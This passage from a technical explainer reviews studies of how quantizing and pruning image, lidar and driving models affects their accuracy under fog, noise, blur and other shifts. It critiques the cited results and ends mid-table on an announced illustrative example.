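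Lost resolution mattered more than clipping in this network. A detector calibrated on a narrow set of images, such as those from a single sunny afternoon, could clip far more. Developers can check for this by recording the share of each layer's activations that reach the end of the range on clean and shifted images.

### How rounding errors grow from layer to layer

Each layer passes its errors on to the next. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, separate the error after layer ℓ into two parts. For a simple chain of layers in which quantization affects only the weights,

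$$\Delta_\ell = W_\ell\,\Delta_{\ell-1} + (W_\ell-W'_\ell)\,S'_{\ell-1}$$

Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the original network's output at layer $\ell$ minus the quantized network's, $W_\ell$ and $W'_\ell$ are the original and rounded weights, and $S'_{\ell-1}$ is the quantized network's input to that layer. The first term is the error from earlier layers, transformed by this layer, and the second is the error this layer adds.

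Quantization errors can grow from layer to layer. If three layers each have a single weight of 1.5, which quantization rounds to 1.6, an input of 2 produces successive outputs of 3.2, 5.12 and 8.19 instead of 3, 4.5 and 6.75. The error grows from 0.20 to 0.62 to 1.44, or from 7% to 14% to 21% of the correct value. Of the 0.62 after the second layer, 0.30 is the first layer's error multiplied by 1.5, and 0.32 comes from rounding the second layer's weight. In a real layer, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and some layers shrink errors instead of amplifying them.

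The error from rounding a layer's weights depends on the values that reach the layer, so the same rounded weights can do more damage in one image than in another, even if the activations stay in floating point. Where the error arises also matters. Cha and colleagues estimated that the layers following the early blocks of ViT-B could amplify a disturbance about 4.4 times as much as those following the last four.

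The accumulated error is more likely to change a classifier's answer when the top class has only a small lead over the runner-up. An error of 0.7 in the difference between their scores is harmless if the lead is 1.0, but it can change the answer if the lead is 0.54. Cha and colleagues found that corruption shrank this lead by 46%, while the rounding error stayed about the same. A quantized network can therefore make more mistakes in fog even if its rounding error is no larger. This fits Rane's finding that most changed answers came from images whose top two scores were already close.

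### YOLO12 in four number formats

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested YOLO12, a fast detector that comes in five sizes, on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They compared FP32, 16-bit floating point (FP16) and two kinds of 8-bit quantization: static INT8, which uses ranges fixed on a calibration set (here 1,000 clean images), and dynamic quantization, which calculates activation ranges as the network runs. They ran every version except the dynamic one as an *engine*, an executable file that NVIDIA's TensorRT builds for a particular chip.

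The test images had noise, blur, low contrast or heavy JPEG compression. "Low" noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 30 grey levels, and "medium" noise 35 to 55. Priyadershi and Frtunikj give 10 as typical for a working camera, so the low setting is closer to real camera noise.

Karimov and colleagues report relative drops, which were larger for INT8 than for FP32 at both noise levels and every size. With medium blur, the INT8 drop was smaller than the FP32 drop for two sizes, about the same for two and larger for one. Low contrast and JPEG compression mostly caused drops of less than 2% in every format.

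Multiplying each clean score by the share that remained gives the absolute mAP. Each cell below shows the FP32 mAP, the static INT8 mAP, and the gap between them.

| Size | Clean | Low noise | Medium noise | Medium blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 0.405 / 0.333 (0.072) | 0.306 / 0.235 (0.071) | 0.165 / 0.131 (0.034) | 0.352 / 0.289 (0.063) |
| Small | 0.476 / 0.411 (0.065) | 0.388 / 0.314 (0.074) | 0.252 / 0.215 (0.037) | 0.417 / 0.364 (0.053) |
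| Medium | 0.523 / 0.485 (0.037) | 0.453 / 0.402 (0.051) | 0.357 / 0.310 (0.047) | 0.458 / 0.432 (0.026) |
| Large | 0.535 / 0.508 (0.027) | 0.471 / 0.414 (0.056) | 0.376 / 0.356 (0.020) | 0.473 / 0.448 (0.024) |
| Extra-large | 0.551 / 0.520 (0.031) | 0.490 / 0.455 (0.035) | 0.401 / 0.340 (0.062) | 0.486 / 0.442 (0.044) |

The conclusion about noise is weaker when the loss is measured in absolute terms. For the nano model, the gap between the original and quantized versions is about 0.07 on both clean and slightly noisy images, so the clean test gave an accurate estimate of the loss under slight noise. The gap halves under medium noise, but only because both versions have lost most of their ability to detect anything. For the extra-large model, the gap doubles from 0.031 on clean images to 0.062 under medium noise, so a developer who relied on the clean test would have underestimated the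 loss by half.

The large model's gap also appears to double under low noise, but this depends on one odd figure. A second INT8 engine of the same model, built with a different calibration set, had the same clean score and almost the same drops in the other conditions. Under low noise it lost 12.9% instead of 18.4%, which would make the gap 0.028. For the medium model, the second engine lost more under low noise than the first, 22.0% instead of 17.2%. Because only one value was published per setting, it's impossible to tell whether these differences come from calibration, variation between builds or a mistake in the table.

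With dynamic 8-bit quantization, the clean mAP equals the FP32 score to four decimal places at all five sizes, and every relative drop in the main results is identical too. FP16, a much finer format, changed the clean score by up to 0.0004, and it's hard to see how rounding to 8 bits could change it less. Karimov and colleagues take the matching scores to mean that dynamic quantization preserves accuracy. That would be important if true, because ranges set during use can't be out of date when fog arrives.

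The quantization may not have taken effect, for example because the software skipped most layers or the test loaded the original file. Developers can check this in a few minutes. The quantized file should be about a quarter of the original's size, the list of layers should show 8-bit formats, and the raw outputs should differ slightly from the original's.

On the RTX 2070 graphics card used in the study, FP16 was at least as fast as static INT8 at every model size. FP16 took 2.2 ms per image against 2.6 ms for INT8 with the nano model, and 18.2 ms against 18.4 ms with the extra-large one. FP16 also lost almost no accuracy on clean or degraded images, so only a shortage of memory or power could have justified using INT8 on that card.

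### Degraded images in the calibration set

An obvious remedy for badly fitting ranges is to include degraded images in the calibration set. Karimov and colleagues built a second INT8 engine for each size, calibrated on 500 clean and 500 degraded images. The test favored this remedy because the test set contained the same kinds of degradation.

The change made almost no difference for the four smaller sizes, apart from the two odd low-noise figures. It seemed to help the extra-large model, cutting the relative drop from 34.7% to 28.1% under medium noise, from 12.5% to 9.6% under low noise, and from 7.8% to 4.7% on a mixed test set. But the new engine also had a lower clean score (0.503 instead of 0.520), so its drops were measured from a lower starting point.

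| Extra-large model, mAP | Clean calibration set | Half-degraded calibration set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| Low noise | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Medium noise | 0.340 | 0.362 |
| Medium blur | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Mixed degradations | 0.480 | 0.480 |

The only real gain was 0.022 under medium noise, and it came with a loss of 0.017 on clean images. Noisy images could have widened some ranges, which would reduce clipping but increase the step size. Suspiciously, the two engines have the same clean mAP to four decimal places for each of the small, medium and large models. Anyone repeating the experiment should compare the stored ranges to check that the second build didn't reuse the first one's.

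Calibration images do more in some methods than set ranges. AdaRound uses them to decide whether to round each weight up or down. Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization*, ran it with unusual calibration images and then measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Calibration images | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet training photographs | 61.3% | 65.3% | 31.3% |
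| Natural photographs from outside the training distribution | 66.0% | 67.1% | 26.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 18.1% | 37.5% | 12.8% |
| White noise | 6.9% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

All three networks had 4-bit weights. Activations were 4-bit in ResNet-50 and ViT and 8-bit in MobileNetV2. Unfamiliar photographs helped the two convolutional networks but lowered the transformer's score by 4.5 points. Yvinec and colleagues conclude that such methods are robust to the choice of calibration set. That seems fair for natural photographs and convolutional networks, but the other results show how much harm a poor choice can do.

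Other methods use the calibration set to decide how many bits each layer gets. Houache and colleagues tested several of these on a network that removes noise from photographs, with an average of 4 bits per weight. They degraded only the calibration images, in one case by setting half the pixels to zero. With one method, CLADO, output quality fell from 34.4 to 27.8 decibels, a roughly 4.5-fold increase in squared error. With two other methods, including their own, output quality hardly changed.

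A camera fault during the calibration drive could permanently degrade a network, even when it is used in perfect weather. Developers should inspect the calibration images and keep a copy with the engine. They can experiment with adding fog and darkness to the set, but should judge the result by absolute scores on separate clean and shifted images.

### Four-bit weights

*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) studies a scheme that rounds only the weights, to 4 bits, and needs no calibration set. Because the scheme has no activation ranges that could become outdated, any extra loss under shift must come from the rounded weights.

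Quantization lowered the accuracy of DeiT-small, a vision transformer, by 0.9 points on clean ImageNet photographs, from 79.9% to 78.9%. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points under changed contrast, 4.3 under Gaussian noise, 4.1 under shot noise and 3.9 under impulse noise. These losses are 3.0 to 4.7 points larger than the loss on clean photographs. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also found that this gap grew with severity.

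They selected these cases because the loss was greatest, so the average loss over all corruptions must be smaller. The same applies to their results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that tests whether a network handles a style missing from its training. DeiT-small lost 4.0 points on sketches and nothing on the familiar styles, but the next-largest loss they list is 1.4 points, for a smaller model on cartoons.

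Coarser rounding made the gap much worse. The right-hand column averages the same four corruptions:

| Bits per weight | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

At 3 bits the network loses 6 points on clean images, which a developer short of memory might accept, but 22 points on corrupted ones. At 2 bits it no longer works.

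Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues suggest that 4-bit rounding distorts the features a network extracts without destroying what it has learned. Consistent with this, a small trained adapter at the final layer recovered part of the loss. At 2 bits, the adapter recovered almost nothing.

ResNet50, the other network tested, lost only 0.15 points under impulse noise, but its convolutions evidently stayed in full precision, so the result is little evidence of how well convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit weights. ResNet50's file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, while DeiT-small's shrank from 84.2 to 26.2 MB. ResNet50's saving is about what one would get from quantizing only its last layer, which holds two million of its 25 million weights. On PACS, where that layer is tiny, the file size didn't change.

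### Comparing bit widths, and weights with activations

With 8 bits for both weights and activations, the average loss under corruption can be small. Cha and colleagues give these accuracies for ViT-B, averaged over the 15 corruptions at the highest severity:

| Weights and activations | Accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- |
| Full precision | 55.6% |
| 8-bit | 54.4% |
| 6-bit | 47.7% |
| 4-bit | 47.3% |
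| 3-bit | 28.4% |

The 4-bit network does almost as well as the 6-bit one because it uses a different quantization method, AdaLog, which works better at very low bit widths. The number of bits alone doesn't determine how robust a network is. Part of each loss also occurs on clean images. At 3 bits, Cha and colleagues report a drop from clean to corrupted images 1.7 times as large as the full-precision network's, so shift and rounding together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

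Yvinec and colleagues found that using 8-bit instead of 4-bit activations made ResNet less dependent on its calibration set but did not protect MobileNetV2, although the finer steps at 8 bits or more should reduce this dependence. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, ResNet lost only about 1.2 points of accuracy when they calibrated it on extreme images. MobileNetV2 lost about half its accuracy at the same bit widths when they calibrated it on digits or white noise.

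Weight-only quantization avoids the problem of activation ranges. It saves memory, but the chip must still multiply at higher precision, so the network may not run much faster if computation is the bottleneck. DeiT-small's losses show that quantizing only the weights isn't always safe. To find out whether the weights or the activations are responsible in a particular network, developers can build one version with only the weights quantized and another with only the activations quantized, and run both on the same shifted images. If the loss comes mainly from the activations, better ranges may help. If it comes from the weights, a new calibration set probably won't help unless the quantization method also uses that set to round the weights.

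### Stable averages and unstable classes

Yuan and colleagues built each network 50 times in 2023 and found that the choice of calibration images affects accuracy on single classes much more than average accuracy. For the 6-bit MobileNetV2, going from one calibration image to 32 cut the standard deviation of the average accuracy from 0.38 to 0.06 points, and using more than 32 hardly reduced it further. Adding images did little to reduce the variation for single classes. The accuracy on one class still varied by 2.8 points with 1,024 images, about as much as with a single image.

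Using more bits was more effective. At 8 bits, three of the ten listed classes had the same accuracy in all 50 builds. Going from 8 to 6 bits lowered average accuracy only from 72.0% to 70.2%, but accuracy on one class fell from 94.0% to 85.6%, while accuracy on another rose from 62.0% to 65.7%. The detector YOLOv5s was more sensitive. Its mAP on COCO fell from 0.366 to 0.314, and the standard deviation rose from 0.0006 to 0.0041.

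Yuan and colleagues also found that quantization reduced YOLOv5s's average precision much more on large objects than on small or medium ones. Detectors usually score highest on large objects, so they have more precision to lose there, but the loss still matters because a pedestrian close to the car appears large in the image. When they drew half of the calibration images from one class, the accuracy of individual classes changed considerably, but the overrepresented class didn't always improve. A developer therefore can't count on improving cyclist detection by calibrating on more cyclists.

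All of this was on clean images, and single classes may vary even more in fog or noise.

### Testing the exact engine on the target chip

Two programs can quantize the same network to the same number of bits and produce different behaviour. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML, which convert networks for phones and other small devices. These are the changes in accuracy when each program quantized the same CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet20, to 8 bits:

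| | TensorFlow Lite | Core ML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | +0.04 | +0.36 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.35 | −2.67 |
| Zoom blur | +0.25 | +1.98 |

The Core ML version gave a different answer from the original on 181 of 10,000 clean images, compared with 456 for the TensorFlow Lite version. But the Core ML version lost far more accuracy under noise, so a developer who compared the two only on clean images would have picked the one that did worse with a noisy sensor.

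Hu and colleagues found that quantized networks disagreed with the originals more often under distribution shift than on clean data in 241 of 294 comparisons. Measuring accuracy often did not reveal this increase. For one classifier of handwritten digits, 8-bit quantization changed 14 of 10,000 answers on clean images and 542 in simulated fog, although accuracy in fog rose by 0.78 points. Across the simulated shifts, quantization improved accuracy in almost 30% of cases.

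The newer crowd-counting study by Hasan and Peng also found no consistent direction in INT8's effect. INT8 raised the relative degradation under corruption in 44 of 104 comparisons and lowered it in 60, a split that chance could easily produce. The typical change was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for FP16. It was largest for defocus and Gaussian noise, at about 6 points each. So INT8 usually changes how a network responds to corrupted images, but nobody can predict from the format alone whether it will help or hurt.

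Error on clean images can be a misleading measure of a quantized network. On one dataset, the average clean error of MCNN, one of the smallest networks tested, fell slightly from 18.3 to 18.2 people after INT8 quantization, but its error on corrupted images rose from 41.9 to 52.4 people. Quantization can also change which network is best. On another dataset, the network with the lowest error on corrupted images in FP32 was no longer the best in INT8. Developers should therefore compare candidate networks in the format they plan to ship.

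Results can also depend on the chip, because TensorRT builds a separate engine for each one. It may carry out an operation differently or leave different layers in a higher precision. Hasan and Peng measured accuracy on an A100, a server chip, and speed and energy on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer of the kind used in robots. They built both sets of engines from the same quantized files but didn't measure accuracy on corrupted inputs on the Jetson, so small differences there would have gone unnoticed.

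INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of the 104 Jetson measurements, and in 13 of those it also used more energy. The extra steps that convert data between formats may be part of the reason, since networks with more of these steps for their size gained less speed. Developers should measure FP16 on the same computer first, as it may be fast enough.

If a team still needs INT8, it can draw perhaps five calibration sets from different drives and build an engine from each on the vehicle's computer. It should first check that the layers really run in INT8. It can then run all five engines on the clean and shifted test images and compare pedestrian recall as well as the average score. The images should also pass through the vehicle's software for resizing and colour conversion, because a small difference in either step shifts every activation in the network.

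## Testing object detectors and whole driving systems

A classifier's single answer for an image is either right or wrong, but a detector returns a list of boxes and can miss an object, report one that isn't there, mislabel one or put its box in the wrong place. A driving system then uses that list to plan a path. Some of these errors don't change the path, while others cause a collision. Researchers have tested a few compressed detectors under shift, but the main studies of whole driving systems under shift used unpruned, unquantized models, so they don't show how much compression adds to the errors.

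### Errors that mAP hides

Suppose a pedestrian 50 m away is 34 pixels tall in the camera image, and a compressed detector draws a box only 30 pixels tall. The box overlaps the true one by 88%, so it counts as correct at the usual 50% threshold. But software that estimates distance from the box's height would place the pedestrian at 57 m.

The order of the frames doesn't affect mAP either. Two detectors might each find a pedestrian in 180 of 200 frames, at 20 frames a second. One misses every tenth frame, and tracking software can fill those gaps by linking detections over time. The other misses 20 frames in a row, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m without detecting the pedestrian. Boxes can also jitter. If an object's estimated position jumps by 0.5 m between two frames, the object appears to move at 10 m/s until the tracker smooths out the jump.

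Compression could plausibly increase this flicker, because a small change in a confidence score matters most when the score is close to the detection threshold. To measure flicker, developers can run both models on the same labelled clips and record, for each object, the time to first detection, the longest gap, and how often the detector loses the object and finds it again. Simulated weather has to move smoothly from frame to frame, and the standard fog corruption doesn't because it generates a new cloud texture for every image.

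### Pruned detectors on street scenes

In 2021 Cygert and Czyżewski pruned Faster R-CNN, by now an old detector, and trained it on Cityscapes, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. They used gradual magnitude pruning to remove either single weights or whole filters, and the prune ratio followed the schedule

$$s(u)=s_f\left[1-(1-u)^3\right]$$

where $s_f$ is the final ratio and *u* is the elapsed fraction of the pruning period. A network due to lose 70% of its filters has already lost 61% halfway through, which leaves plenty of time to recover.

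The table gives mAP, averaged over five training runs. The first four columns of scores are for Cityscapes, with corruptions at medium severity. The last two are for models trained on daytime images from EuroCity Persons and tested on real day and night images.

| Removed | Clean | Blur | Weather | Digital | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.352 | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.468 | 0.392 |
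| 50% of weights | 0.351 | 0.047 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.462 | 0.396 |
| 80% of weights | 0.338 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.450 | 0.383 |
| 95% of weights | 0.323 | 0.029 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.414 | 0.331 |
| 30% of filters | 0.352 | 0.037 | 0.134 | 0.135 | 0.457 | 0.382 |
| 50% of filters | 0.337 | 0.027 | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.444 | 0.363 |
| 70% of filters | 0.330 | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.431 | 0.340 |

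Removing 30% of the filters left the clean score at 0.352 but cut the score from 0.049 to 0.037 under blur and from 0.152 to 0.134 in simulated weather. A clean test would have missed this loss completely. At 70%, pruning cost 0.022 on clean images and 0.064 in weather, nearly three times as much. Weight pruning was better behaved. Removing 80% of the weights cost 0.014 both on clean images and in weather. Unfortunately, filter pruning is the kind that speeds up ordinary chips. (Karimov and colleagues' quantized YOLO12 detectors showed no such consistent pattern.)

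The models trained without noisy images all scored zero under noise, including the original, so those results don't show how compression affects performance under noise. Models trained on noisy images scored above zero, and removing 70% of the filters cut their score under noise by almost half. The abstract's claim that compression only slightly affects performance under blur also applies to these models. In the models trained without noisy images, the same pruning more than halved the score under blur, although the absolute loss of 0.026 was close to the loss on clean images.

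Real darkness increased the loss from pruning much less than simulated weather did. Removing 70% of the filters caused a loss of 0.037 by day and 0.052 at night, and at lower pruning ratios the two losses were within 0.01 of each other. Cygert and Czyżewski give no spread for their five runs, so differences that small may be due to chance.

Pruning affected some classes far more than others. These average precisions are for clean images, from models trained with altered copies of the images:

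| Class | Cityscapes, unpruned | Cityscapes, 70% of filters removed | BDD100K, unpruned | BDD100K, 70% of filters removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.318 | 0.266 |
| Rider | 0.404 | 0.394 | 0.256 | 0.193 |
| Car | 0.577 | 0.559 | 0.408 | 0.388 |
| Truck | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.392 | 0.322 |
| Bus | 0.495 | 0.432 | 0.417 | 0.339 |
| Train | 0.222 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
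| Motorcycle | 0.256 | 0.221 | 0.218 | 0.150 |
| Bicycle | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.221 | 0.163 |
| mAP | 0.367 | 0.324 | 0.279 | 0.228 |

On Cityscapes, trains, buses and trucks accounted for about 70% of the fall in mAP, while cars lost only 3% of their score. The BDD100K results are more worrying for safety because riders and bicycles lost about a quarter of their scores and motorcycles lost almost a third.

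Cars are by far the most common class in both datasets, so the rarity of other classes probably explains part of this. Cygert and Czyżewski add that some classes are harder to detect because other objects often hide them or they resemble another class. When they gave rare classes more weight in training, the pruned network's score for trains on Cityscapes rose from 0.100 to 0.184, so a lack of capacity does not fully explain the original low score.

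The study doesn't break its weather results down by class, but its example images suggest errors to look for. The pruned detector missed a partly hidden motorcycle, and pruned models tended to report more objects that weren't there when the images were noisy.

### Lidar detectors

A newer study, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026), did test compressed lidar detectors under corruption. It used the KITTI and ONCE driving datasets and two detectors. PointRCNN works on individual lidar points, while SECOND first groups them into small cubes. Each test scan received one of six corruptions at severity 4 of 5: missing points, extra points, jitter, background clutter, rain or snow.

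The table gives average precision (0 to 100) for cars on KITTI. "Retrained" is the full-size detector trained on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans.

| | PointRCNN, clean | PointRCNN, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80.7 | 61.0 | 81.6 | 62.2 |
| Retrained | 80.0 | 64.7 | 78.0 | 67.8 |
| Weights pruned by size | 62.8 | 49.2 | 79.0 | 65.3 |
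| Weights pruned with rewinding | 77.9 | 62.3 | 78.7 | 65.1 |
| Channels pruned | 77.8 | 56.8 | 78.8 | 66.2 |
| Narrower network | 80.0 | 64.4 | 79.1 | 67.1 |

The last row shows the study's proposed network, which has fewer channels and processes less of the scan. Han and colleagues report that it beat the originals under corruption by 4.0 points, averaged across both datasets, both detectors and three classes. But unlike the originals, it was trained on the same kinds of corruption used in the test, so the retrained detector is the fairer baseline for measuring how much performance is lost by using a smaller network.

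All three pruned versions of SECOND scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the retrained detector on clean scans but 1.7 to 2.8 points lower on corrupted ones, a weakness that testing only on clean scans would not reveal.

Han and colleagues specify the training mixture for the retrained detector and for their own, but not for the pruned ones, which adds some uncertainty to this comparison. The pruned versions of SECOND beat the original by about 3 to 4 points under corruption, which is hard to explain unless they were also trained on corrupted scans. It is less clear whether the channel-pruned PointRCNN was, because it scored below the original. Its 8-point loss against the retrained detector may therefore come partly from different training data.

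The narrower network stayed within 0.8 points of the retrained one under corruption. With PointRCNN on KITTI, it ran about 20% faster than the original and used less than half the memory. The two weight-pruned versions were hardly any faster than the original and used slightly more memory. All these measurements were taken on a desktop graphics card.

ONCE allows a comparison by distance. For cars on corrupted scans, the results with SECOND were:

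| | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | Over 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 72.3 | 41.1 | 25.6 |
| Weights pruned by size | 66.0 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Weights pruned with rewinding | 69.6 | 38.0 | 22.7 |
| Channels pruned | 71.7 | 40.0 | 24.2 |

Pruning by size lowered the detector's score by 6 or 7 points at every distance, which is 9% of the full-size detector's score for nearby cars but 24% for those over 50 m away. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds, so a planner's early warnings come from detections beyond that distance. A single average across all distances would mostly reflect the nearer cars if the dataset contained more of them.

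The results for pedestrians and cyclists don't include the retrained detector, so they can't isolate the effect of compression. One of them also looks wrong, because the channel-pruned SECOND scored higher for cyclists on corrupted KITTI scans (47.3) than on clean ones (44.8). Pruning had already lowered its clean precision by 22 points.

### Bird's-eye-view detectors

Bird's-eye-view detectors combine the images from several cameras into one map of the objects around the car. Besides finding an object, they have to estimate where it is in three dimensions. The nuScenes detection score therefore combines mAP with the errors in position, size, orientation, velocity, and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

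The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares representative detectors on nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of the nuScenes dataset. Its corruption error measures each detector against a fixed reference model, DETR3D. These comparisons are between designs and don't measure the effect of compression, but a developer could measure it on the same benchmark by using the uncompressed original as the reference.

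Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-PETR*, compressed multi-camera detectors but tested them only on the ordinary nuScenes validation set. Converting four versions of the PETR detector family to INT8 cut their mAP by an average of 58%. In the worst case from the paper's later, more detailed results, mAP fell from 0.407 to 0.064. For the objects the detector still found, the average position error rose from 0.72 to 1.17 m and the orientation error from 24 to 48 degrees.

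Velocity error, however, fell in all five single-frame models in those results. Quantization is very unlikely to have improved the estimates. The benchmark calculates position and velocity errors only for objects that the detector finds, so a detector that misses difficult objects can appear more precise. Developers should compare these errors on the objects that both the original and quantized models find, and count the misses separately.

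Much of the damage arose because PETR adds a code for each pixel's position to image features that have a much smaller range. The code's values ran from about −127 to 127, while the features stayed within about ±3. When both share one 8-bit step size, that step is about 1, so the features get only seven levels. Yu and colleagues redesigned the code to stay within ±30, which gives the features roughly 30 levels, and changed how the network rounds its attention scores. Quantization then lowered mAP by at most 1.3% for single-frame models and by about 2% for models that combine frames over time.

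The repair is convincing on clean data. But fog might shrink the image features and leave them with fewer of the recovered levels, so the repaired detector still needs to be tested on degraded images.

### From detections to planned paths

Some detection errors, such as detecting a pedestrian half a second late, may change the vehicle's path, while others, such as missing a car parked behind it, may not. To measure these effects on recorded drives, testers give a driving model the images, compare its planned path with the human driver's, and check whether following the planned path would cause a collision. This is an *open-loop* test, because the model's plans don't affect which images it receives next.

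Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, ran this test on six models that go from camera images to a planned path. One is UniAD, which detects and tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans a path in a single network. These are the results on nuScenes, averaged over plans 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead, with Gaussian noise at severity 5:

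| Model | Path error, clean | Path error, noise | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 5.29 m | 1.61% | 5.13% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.38 m | 0.29% | 0.95% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.80 m | 0.07% | 0.31% |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 m | 1.50 m | 0.30% | 1.30% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.77 m | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.65 m | 0.18% | 0.25% |

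Under noise, UniAD's path error rose by about half, while its collision rate more than tripled. In snow, its path error was smaller (1.18 m), but its collision rate was slightly higher (0.97%). Path error is therefore a poor substitute for counting collisions.

Simulated fog raised UniAD's collision rate only to 0.32%. This fog comes from the same software as the Cityscapes-C corruptions and doesn't thicken with distance, so the result is weak evidence about real fog. The noise, by contrast, is far stronger than a working camera should produce.

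The collision counts are also small. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so UniAD's rates correspond to roughly 17 and 57 colliding plans, from at most 150 scenes. The increase is probably real, because the rate rose for all six models, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

Driving in a new city can degrade a driving system's performance as much as input noise does. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on drives in Boston, where its collision rate was 0.01%. In three parts of Singapore, the rate was 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51%, without any simulated corruption.

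None of the six models was pruned or quantized. DistillDrive learned partly from a teacher model, but it has 97 million parameters to SparseDrive's 86 million, so the distillation was meant to improve planning rather than shrink the network. These results therefore show how shift affects a driving system, but they don't measure the added effect of compression. That effect can't be calculated from the loss in mAP either, because the harm depends on which objects the detector misses.

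### Driving models that reason in language

Like some other newer models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 writes a short reason for each manoeuvre. It also plans 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested it in noise and fog, its average path error rose by 0.30 m under the strongest noise, but by up to 0.36 m at stop signals and 0.34 m behind another vehicle, where errors matter a lot. Following a vehicle had been its most accurate task on clean images.

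The explanations show how a perception error affects the driving plan. In one case, the model correctly planned to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With noise added, it planned to stay in its lane, and the explanation was that nothing needed its attention. The strongest noise changed the explanation in 53% of scenes.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report that this noise moved the planned path by more than 5 m in 71% of scenes, which they consider enough to leave the lane. They seem to have misread their own measure. The shift they report averages about 10 m over all conditions, yet the clean and degraded plans both stay about 2 m from the true path on average. These figures are consistent only if the shift is the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points. A shift of 5 m then means about 0.6 m per point.

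The model has 10 billion parameters and needs 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a server chip, so a car would need a much faster version. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested only the full model and call the robustness of quantized or distilled versions an open question.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared language-based models with two conventional models, UniAD and VAD, on 5,689 nuScenes frames. The right-hand column averages each model's collision rate in darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, at three severities each.

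| Model | Uses language | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | No | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| VAD | No | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Yes | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | Yes | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based models are more robust to degraded sensors. This is true of their own RoboDriveVLM, but OpenEMMA is a doubtful example. Its collision rate hardly changed because it was already high, and it did worse than VAD under corruption. It also receives the car's speed and steering history for the past five seconds, and fog would barely affect a model that relies mostly on that history.

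UniAD's results depend heavily on the test set-up. Fog raised its collision rate from 0.13% to 0.56% here, but only from 0.29% to 0.32% in the test by Fang and colleagues, so these rates are mainly useful for comparisons within one study.

None of these systems is a pruned or quantized version of another. The benchmark's "bit errors" test, which Liao and colleagues link to quantization, garbles letters in the model's written instructions. Quantization changes the numbers inside the network, so this test can't replace testing a quantized model.

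### A paired closed-loop test

In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives a simulated car, and each action affects what it sees next. Unlike an open-loop test, this can show whether a late detection leads to late braking and leaves less room for the next decision, or is harmless because the model recovers in the following frames.

The usual benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.

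Fang and colleagues ran five uncompressed models on ten of these routes, with and without severity-5 noise. SparseDriveV2 was the worst affected. With noise, it collided on eight routes instead of two, and its driving score fell from 82.6 to 40.6. SimLingo, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as linking language instructions to control, fell from 89.0 to 68.6 and collided on four routes instead of two. Ten routes are too few to conclude much from SimLingo's additional collisions. If only two routes changed, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance.

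Closed-loop tests of compressed models are practical. *Orion-Lite* (2026) distilled a driving model that reasons in language into one that uses only camera images, and scored the result on all 220 routes. To measure how compression interacts with shift, the original and the compressed model both have to drive every route twice, once with clean images and once with degraded ones. Invented results might look like this:

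| Routes with a collision, of 220 | Clean | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
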